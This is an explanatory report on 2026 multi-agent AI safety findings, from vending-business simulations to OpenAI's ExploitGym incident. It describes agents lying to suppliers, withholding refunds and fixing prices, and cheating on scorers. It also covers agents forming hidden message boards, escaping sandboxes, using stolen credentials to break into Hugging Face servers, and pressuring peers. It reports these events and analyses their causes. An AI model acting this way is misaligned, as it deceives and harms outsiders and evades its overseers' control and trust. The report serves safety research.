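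Collaboration was harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and every game was bad. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but completed few of them, partly because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high completion rate with much shared work. A tester who measured only the completion rate would have mistaken agents that avoided one another for good collaborators.

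Results improved within months, at least when one agent directed the others. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2, which it released in November, led more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system.

### Competing vending businesses

Andon Labs runs a longer test of how agents treat one another when money is at stake. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is its final bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these businesses in the same location, where their agents can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July round, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew their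 competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were.

Opus 4.6 behaved badly in both versions. According to the website Claude World, it organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena and recruited all three competitors. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them, and obtained a 40% discount. Inc. reports that it promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. In its review of the year, the agent listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

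Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about refunds and formed cartels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena even though it paid refunds and quoted real prices to suppliers, but it too joined cartels.

In its *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (2026), which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic says that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic therefore removed this training for Opus 4.8.

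Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. Andon Labs found no lying or attempts to gain power over competitors. However, Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. The system card also reports that it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Training agents to resist exploitation may therefore also teach them to exploit others.

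The lost training probably does not explain the whole drop in earnings. When Andon Labs reduced how much Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, the model performed much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to summarise, and so forget, more often. The improvement in honesty may also have other causes, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may differ in more than this training.

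Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. The system card's account of Andon Labs' review covers the single-business version and does not mention the cartels, so anyone reading only the card would get a better impression of the model than the Arena results justify.

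The improvement did not last. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it do so. The post speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily others could detect an offence, not on how much harm it would do. In July, Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic had said in May that it was developing new business training that would preserve honesty, but these results do not show whether that training caused the behaviour.

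Press coverage made Opus 5's misconduct sound more profitable than it was. According to the headline of an article summarised by TechFeed, Opus 5 colluded with rivals to win the simulation. But Opus 5's record average balance of $11,182 came from the version without rivals. In the July Arena round, it came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

### Group tests in system cards

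The two evaluations in the multi-agent chapter of the Opus 4.8 system card mainly measure whether several agents work better than one. The table lists both, along with the vending simulation from elsewhere in the card.

| Evaluation | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent BrowseComp | Agents search the web for facts that are hard to find | Accuracy, time and tokens used |
| Multi-agent ProgramBench | Agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation | Score on hidden tests, time and tokens used |
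| Vending-Bench 2 | One agent runs a business and deals with suppliers and customers | Final balance, plus Andon Labs' review of its conduct |

On BrowseComp, a team of five agents answered 85.4% of questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for a single agent, and took about a fifth of the time. A lead agent that delegated all the searching to others reached 88.5%. These results can help customers decide how to arrange their agents, but they don't show whether the agents were inclined to collude against someone.

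The card also includes an audit of single agents with Petri, a tool that simulates users and other systems. The reviewers, Meridian Labs (a non-profit) and the UK's AI Security Institute, found only one clear case in which Opus 4.8 seriously compromised AI safety measures. Another AI system had proposed the bad behaviour, and Opus 4.8 went along with it. One case cannot establish a rate, but it suggests that audits should include requests from other agents as well as from people.

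The summary of the July Opus 5 card reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is consistent with the model's conduct in the Arena, because lying to suppliers and fixing prices were not new. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The Opus 5.5 card, published three weeks later, keeps it at "low".

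### Conflict by design and awareness of testing

The designers of these experiments created much of the conflict. Anthropic gave three agents orders that they could not all carry out, and Andon Labs told its agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance. Neither company asked for sabotage or lies, so the results show what the models do under pressure but, as with the queueing experiment, not how often they face it in ordinary use. If, to use invented figures, one job in 10,000 involved contradictory orders and half of those led to sabotage, sabotage would occur in one job in 20,000. Anthropic's experiment helps to estimate only how often contradictory orders lead to sabotage. The company has seen similar behaviour in real use, so such orders do occur there, but it does not estimate how often.

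It is also unclear how the agents would have behaved if they had believed the situation was real. In the vending simulation, recognising the test could make a model behave better or worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Sonnet 4.5, which had refused on ethical grounds. An agent that behaves well only because it fears punishment may stop when it expects no one to notice.

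More realistic tests may not solve this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell real records from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic takes some reassurance from an experiment in which suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested changed its behaviour only modestly. That experiment did not involve groups of competing agents, and Anthropic does not report how often the agents in the conversion experiment suspected a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

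Newer models were better at making truces, detecting lies and sharing information, but their honesty in business improved with Opus 4.8 and then deteriorated. Good conduct in one test was also a poor predictor of conduct in another. Mythos 5 ended almost every fight over the program in a truce, but in a separate test it used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the barriers in that test, and most of the tasks could not be solved without crossing them, so these percentages also describe behaviour under pressure.

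In AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, agents from several developers each have a computer, share a group chat and work on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, while the public watches. Unlike experiments built around an invented conflict, the project has agents deal with real websites and real people over long periods, which makes it good for noticing behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But the goals and models change over time, and nobody can rerun a week many times with one detail changed, so the project is much less useful for measuring how often a behaviour occurs or finding its cause.

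## Unauthorised coordination by agents under test, May to August 2026

Anthropic and Andon Labs put their agents together on purpose. The agents in OpenAI's tests of spring and summer 2026 were supposed to work in isolation, but they formed a group.

Two reports of 26 August 2026 describe what happened. OpenAI's report is the main source for events before July, the company's response and everything after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, wrote the other after spending six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning from 7 to 13 July. Nearly everything known about how the agents organised themselves comes from their report. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential details from the text. OpenAI's report also draws on their work, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate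 investigations would be.

### The first notes, May to early July

On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many of OpenAI's agents shared. The note named the file and asked readers to upload it.

Agents had written files to the store since at least 20 April, but this is the first known note to other agents. The next day, others began to leave similar requests. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the store, so they could write there without exploiting a flaw. By late June, agents working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had taken administrator control of the store and were using the notes to pass on commands, credentials and results. Wijk and colleagues saw only one record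 from this period, and it fits this account. It describes an agent coming across a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable. Staff investigated, found the security breach and took the store offline on 5 July. They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July, which erased the messages, and they stopped giving new agents the shared login. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

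### The intrusion and its discovery

Within about a day, agents had a new message board in the rebuilt store, this time using folder names as messages. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. Both times may be right, because the agent that started the main board had been creating test folders for seven hours before it used one to ask for help.

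Agents also exploited software flaws to leave their isolated environments and reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

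Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect something outside the agents' control ended the runs. The eleven agents that had done the most to coordinate the attack had all stopped by early that day. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems. That day, agents running on another unreleased model had found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the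 intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July.

### How many agents took part

The roughly 1,200 agents on the main board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on Internal Model 1 (IM1), an unreleased OpenAI research model that Wijk and colleagues call HPIM. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

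GPT-5.6 Sol made up a larger share of the agents on the board than of those in the attack. OpenAI's search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 records from IM1 and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 10% of the total. Combined with the attack figures, these counts imply that about 60% of the IM1 agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less prone to joining, but its agents may also have run at different times or had less time to work, and its 5% share of the attack is only an estimate.

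The 700 participants were 58% of the agents that ever used the board, but this understates how readily agents joined, because some had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

The 90% figure is a poor guide to what a randomly chosen agent would do, because the agents that used the board were not a typical sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board. Those that found it had usually been looking for a way to cheat on a task they could not complete honestly.

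### A scorer the agents misunderstood

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag.

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested that they could calculate the flag for any task. Another agent later extracted its real flag and confirmed that the calculation gave the same result. The agents could then have submitted their calculated flags, but they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

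As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and a calculated flag would have earned full marks without the work the agents faked to support it.

Most of the group's later research, including the attack on Hugging Face, therefore could not have raised any agent's score above what a calculated flag would have earned. It may have lowered some scores, because the agents that stopped suddenly on 12 July probably had not submitted anything. The investigators did not closely study what agents submitted, so this conclusion is based on how the scoring worked rather than on a comparison of scores.

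The misunderstanding helps to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Its best guess was that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

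The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap. The investigators' account is probably more accurate than OpenAI's, because the agents could already calculate their flags and many were confident that their tasks had no honest solution. But an agent that believed it had to show proper working would also have had a use for someone else's solution, so OpenAI's account is incomplete rather than wrong.

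### From requests for help to a division of labour

The main board began with a post from an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. The agent had concluded that the task was impossible and asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had started this, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

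The agents asked many questions and made many requests on the first evening, but they soon began to share findings more often than they asked for them. Wijk and colleagues classified the messages sent up to 13 July using simple rules, based mainly on how each message began. They counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 requests, 6,700 reports of results and 3,800 messages that coordinated work. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, and many wrote scripts to send files to one another in pieces.

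About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work to other agents.

It directed them towards replacing the program under attack with an easier version, altering the records of their own work, and interfering with the scoring. These three approaches accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began.

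The successor became an important manager but never controlled the whole group. It sent hundreds of assignments. Its share of the board's total was about 20% on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment from the successor, either directly or through other agents.

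Useful habits also spread without a manager. Agents made personal mailboxes, folders in which others could leave them messages, because they could see the benefit. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list had become too crowded, and it told others how to use its mailbox. Its first correspondent had no mailbox, so the reply had to go on the main list. By 11 July, the second agent's mailbox held 12 entries, including some of that agent's own status notes. Another agent saw a similar mailbox, reasoned that a short list would be easier to read, and made one that eventually held 124 entries.

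The group's research produced less than its organisation might suggest. Agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack and placed them in the shared store, but the investigators never saw the test use one. The investigators also never saw the agents find a general way to fool the scorer the agents imagined.

Sharing also spread mistakes. The agents' computers sometimes restarted unexpectedly, and agents hoped that a restart would load one of their easier programs. One agent used the interval between two waves of restarts to predict another, and persuaded others to hurry their plans. The wave did not come at the predicted time.

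### Rules for holding and stopping

Agents that share files and equipment can easily undo one another's work. The agents on the board developed rules to prevent this, using words such as HOLD, STOP, VETO and "owner". Agents used a hold to ask others to leave something alone and a veto to block a proposed action. An owner was in charge of a shared item.

The rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a file disappeared, and its owner, the only one supposed to replace it, did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It tested the copy, looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it uploaded the file. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left the file in its care.

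In other cases, the rules had little practical effect. One agent proposed a riskier action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a hold, and suspected a "reckless or malign" agent. A third saw that many agents were ignoring a hold but decided to follow it.

The rules also affected what agents thought they were allowed to do. After obtaining credentials for a cloud computing service, one agent reasoned that there was no hold on them and that the board did not prohibit their use, so it was free to see what they gave access to. The board had no authority to grant their use, so the agent was treating its peers' silence as permission. The rules kept the agents from interfering with one another but did not protect outsiders, and may have made unauthorised actions seem more legitimate.

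On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. The agents responded by adopting digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the group had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents that found the board after 13 July also learned to sign, so the practice outlasted many of the agents that introduced it.

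### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the information the group wanted was available only to an agent willing to risk its own task. Agents could not observe the scorer, for example, because they stopped running once they submitted their work. On 9 July, an agent proposed that others leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. An agent that did this could fail its task if it made a mistake, and any information would arrive too late to help it.

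Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this. Some set off their own alarms by accident and apologised to the board. A few of the programs reported that something had read the flag, but gave no details. Interest faded until the successor to PHASEONE10841 revived the project and appointed agents to recruit volunteers. Early on 11 July, a volunteer that had received files and suggestions from about a dozen others sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

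Other experiments were more dangerous for the volunteers. One agent agreed to try to force its computer to restart and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning that the loss was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. In another experiment, agents tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, hoping an easier one would replace it. One volunteer received permission on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

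Recruiters sometimes pressured reluctant agents. After one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent told it that its score was already lost, that the results would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. In its reasoning, the volunteer mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it followed through.

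These volunteers may still have cared about their own success, but many had little budget left or considered themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one concluded. The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer was more cautious. It considered a riskier version for its own run, judged that the information was not worth the danger, and removed the program minutes before it submitted.

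The volunteers probably gave up more than they believed. The scorer had no check on how an agent had obtained its flag, so a "poisoned" agent could still have passed. If it crashed its own run before submitting in order to learn about such a check, it lost its chance to pass.

### Joining or refusing the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a small side project. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on the site that might contain useful records, and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. Another agent, 38148c, found some the next day. Agents then also tried legitimate methods, such as asking dataset owners for access. A few received it, but others got no reply.

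Early on 11 July, 38148c found a way into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced it and posted the method to the board. A third abandoned its own project, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The share of the board's agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. New coordinators assigned agents to separate parts of the attack, which the agents called lanes, and by the afternoon most of the board's traffic was about the attack.

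The successor to PHASEONE10841 was not one of the main coordinators. It sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym programs. They found none, and it appeared to lose interest.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found that these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, but it kept using stolen credentials.

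The clearest refusal came after an agent with access to somebody else's email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto was signed 38148C, so it probably came from the agent that had found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face. That agent apparently objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

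The email case suggests that an objection on the board could stop an action, at least when an agent had asked for objections. Wijk and colleagues describe no similar objection that stopped the attack as a whole. They searched the records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a round of tests in which agents again acted outside their intended limits. AISI ran the tests but did not develop the models, so its report gives a first-hand account of the test conditions but an outsider's account of the models' behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The agents therefore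 did not need to escape to reach real people.

The tests ran from 25 to 28 July and consisted of 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted AISI's technical paper on his blog, reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the actions occurred in 10 runs and that the tests involved seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run.

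In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a human software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

"Unsanctioned" has a weaker meaning here than in OpenAI's tests. The ExploitGym instructions limited agents to the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not explicitly tell them what they were prohibited from doing there. These agents went beyond what the testers intended, but did not necessarily break a stated rule.

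Agents acted outside the limits in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but nine of those ten were apparently runs of Mythos 5. If AISI had divided its tests equally between the models, each would have had 17 or 18 runs, and Mythos 5 would have acted outside the limits in about half of its runs. The actual proportion depends on how many runs it had.

There is also evidence of coordination between runs, though much less than in OpenAI's case. Wijk and colleagues, citing AISI's report, mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. If so, the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. But their brief mention does not include how many runs were involved or what the agents exchanged, so it does not establish that Mythos 5 agents divided work or appointed coordinators as the IM1 agents did. Any contact between runs would also make the 8% a less reliable estimate of how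 often a single agent acts this way, because one agent's message could have influenced several others.

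## What caused the coordination

OpenAI describes the July incident as an "outlier scenario" in which several unusual conditions coincided. Its explanation involves four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adoption of other agents' goals. To find out where these came from, the company reviewed the reasoning and actions recorded in millions of past training and evaluation runs.

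### Reward hacking and impossible tasks

Training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, submitted that copy as its own work and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test social media site, but its tools couldn't set the time. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time.

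OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most cheating is less dramatic than these examples and consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program. OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalize in training.

Agents have a stronger reason to cheat when a task has no honest solution. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

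According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the specified way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, many more than the 198 that OpenAI counted as never answered correctly by any model. Both figures could be right, because a model could reach the flag through a different weakness from the one specified. Some of the 198 may be possible but too hard for current models.

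OpenAI's models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and they often turned to forbidden methods as time went on. An agent that gave up on an impossible task after an hour would probably have caused little trouble. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the message board.

More time to come across the board could explain this last finding, even if long work did not make agents more willing to misbehave. An agent with a constant 1% chance per hour of finding the board would do so in about 10% of ten-hour runs and 39% of fifty-hour runs. Under either explanation, the budgets mattered, and OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning than its products allow.

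### Learning to communicate

OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through an official collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few subordinate agents, divide a task among them and exchange information. During training, agents occasionally used improvised channels even when they did not have the tool.

OpenAI's review suggests that the coordination began with agents writing notes in shared storage, often as reminders to themselves or to test the system. Another agent would find a note, infer that other agents were present, and realise that it could use the same storage to reach them. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI's report, an agent puts its answer to question 12 into a web address on a shared page and asks for the answer to question 19.

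OpenAI believes that the models generalised from their training with the collaboration tool, applying what they had learned there to situations where nobody had authorised them to communicate.

An OpenAI researcher mentioned collaboration training to the outside investigators as a possible cause, but the investigators did not test this explanation. Their agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and they had no opportunity to run experiments on IM1, the research model behind most of the activity.

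Training could have produced the behaviour without the collaboration tool. An agent that gets a missing file or an answer from another agent is more likely to pass its task and earn a reward, so training would favour looking for notes even in a model that had never used the tool. OpenAI says training did reinforce the behaviour once it had begun. It also says IM1's training overlapped with the period when agents had an unintended message board, so IM1 may have learned to use message boards by using one.

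OpenAI's measurements only partly support this alternative. A behaviour that training rewards should become more common, but in one training run that contributed to IM1, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. However, more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

If training agents to collaborate caused the coordination, a developer could change that training. Shared resources would be a harder cause to remove, because agents share resources in many kinds of training. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) also says he would find the behaviour less worrying if collaboration training largely explained it. He reports that in the AISI tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used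 GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to collaborate in a similar way, so these tests do not settle the cause.

The communication itself was less unusual than OpenAI's description suggests. Several researchers at the company told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise various kinds of message boards since at least May. In July, other agents started a separate board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its first request for help, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. If PHASEONE10841 had never posted, another agent would probably have started a similar board.

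### Working for other agents

OpenAI also says messages from other agents caused agents to deviate from their own goals. The best evidence is in the agents' reasoning, where one agent considered that it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when so many others had their own tasks and deadlines.

Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and noticed no agents leaving the general research to others while they concentrated on their own tasks. Agents that cared only about their own scores would have had good reason to do either. The agents did, however, tend to prefer work that would also help with their own tasks.

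Wanting to help others was a less common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, while 66 had a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and nearly all wanted information about the scorer. Agents could have several motives, but most apparently had their own reasons to join. Adopting other agents' goals therefore probably explains the attack less well than it explains the experiments in which agents risked their own tasks.

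### Did the group change its members?

The agents may already have been willing to misbehave, in which case the group multiplied the effect by bringing them together and spreading their methods. Or contact with other agents may have made them willing to do things they would have refused to do alone. A thorough enough test of single agents could reveal the problem in the first case but could miss it entirely in the second.

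Some agents broke rules without encouragement. On 8 May, four days before the first known note to other agents, an agent in a training run could not open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a flaw in the shared software store. In July, two agents independently broke out of their isolated environments into the machines that hosted them.

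The way agents found the message board also favours the first explanation. If one agent in twenty were willing to attack an outside company, and only those agents searched the shared store and found the board, nearly every agent on the board would join an attack, even though none had changed its mind. Anderson suggests that the agents on the board were probably easier to influence because they were already trying to cheat, and that this may also explain why none is known to have tried to report or stop the group.

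Wanting to cheat on a test does not fully explain a willingness to break into a company. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson takes this kind of reasoning as a sign that the group made the agents' individual failures worse.

The quotation gives two reasons, and the agent might have continued because of the first alone. Researchers could check this with a test like the one Fish and colleagues used on pricing agents, by removing the words about peers from this agent's reasoning and seeing whether it still continued.

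The sudden growth of the attack is also ambiguous. The posts that set it off showed agents that others were taking part, but also gave them a method that worked. Some agents may have been willing all along and lacked only a way to join.

Contact with the group also changed what agents believed. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the incident as cultural transmission, in which ideas pass from one agent to another. It points out that a pioneering agent shared its mistaken interpretation of the scoring along with its findings. Later agents accepted that interpretation, which gave them more reason to attack Hugging Face, even if they were no more willing to break rules than before.

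One agent refused to join the attack and another vetoed the email to a dataset's owner, so the group's influence had limits. But refusals were rare, and it is unclear how many more agents would have refused alone, because there was no comparison group of isolated agents with the same opportunity.

The evidence from July firmly supports the view that some agents were already willing to break rules, and that the group gave them methods and beliefs that made more harm possible. The group probably also changed what some agents were willing to do, especially those that gave up their own tasks under pressure. This is harder to establish because agents might have been willing to help peers from the start without anyone noticing, since an isolated agent has no peers to help.

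### Organisations of agents compared with single agents

Experiments outside OpenAI provide better evidence that a group can behave worse than its members would alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to groups of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants to a business whose goals created a temptation to harm people. The researchers based these tasks on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One task was to find ways to increase a regional bank's profits, based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had sought higher profits through discriminatory lending.

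The other two tasks involved writing software. In one, agents built a system to recommend news articles, using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. In the other, they decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The groups did better at the business goals but worse on ethics. An AI judge scored the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. In a task about increasing the use of a social media service, single agents averaged 6.53 and groups averaged 3.41.

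Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about 22% of it. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from groups also gave the groups' proposals lower scores.

The researchers identified two main causes. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a problem stopped considering the ethical limits on the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct those that misbehaved. When some agents refused to contribute, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them, so the final proposal rarely reflected the objections.

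A group can leave out the members that refuse, and it can divide harmful work so that no member considers the whole. Neither cause requires any agent to become more willing to do harm. In July, agents also divided the attack into separate lanes, and when one refused, the others could continue. But many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, so losing sight of the whole was probably a less important cause there than in the consultancy.

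Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model has this gap. They also gave their agents roles and a common goal, whereas OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and found one another. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a single agent's good behaviour may not carry over to a group, but weaker evidence about why the July group formed or attacked.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tests social influence more directly. The researchers falsely told agents that most of their peers supported a position, which could lead the agents to adopt positions they would reject alone. In a simulated population, a large enough minority that never changed its view could push the rest past a tipping point, after which they kept the new view even when the minority left. These results support the idea that agents can change because of what their peers appear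 to think, although expressing an opinion is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers.

### How misbehaviour spreads

Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and, according to Anderson, found the risks easy to mitigate at present. He adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, because researchers would need to guess which ideas would arise and catch on in a real group.

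*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent received an idea through its instructions and tried to spread it by messaging others. Two of the four ideas were benign, including concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two were misaligned, including the view that AI should dominate humans. The misaligned ideas generally spread less easily. They spread mainly on Google's Gemini, while the benign ones spread on both models tested.

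The layout of the network also affected how far ideas spread. Ideas that the researchers had developed in a network where every agent could contact every other often failed to spread more than one step in a more divided network. OpenAI's agents all shared a message board, so an idea could reach any of them in one step. The attack may also have spread more easily than a demand for AI supremacy because agents could see it as help with their tasks.

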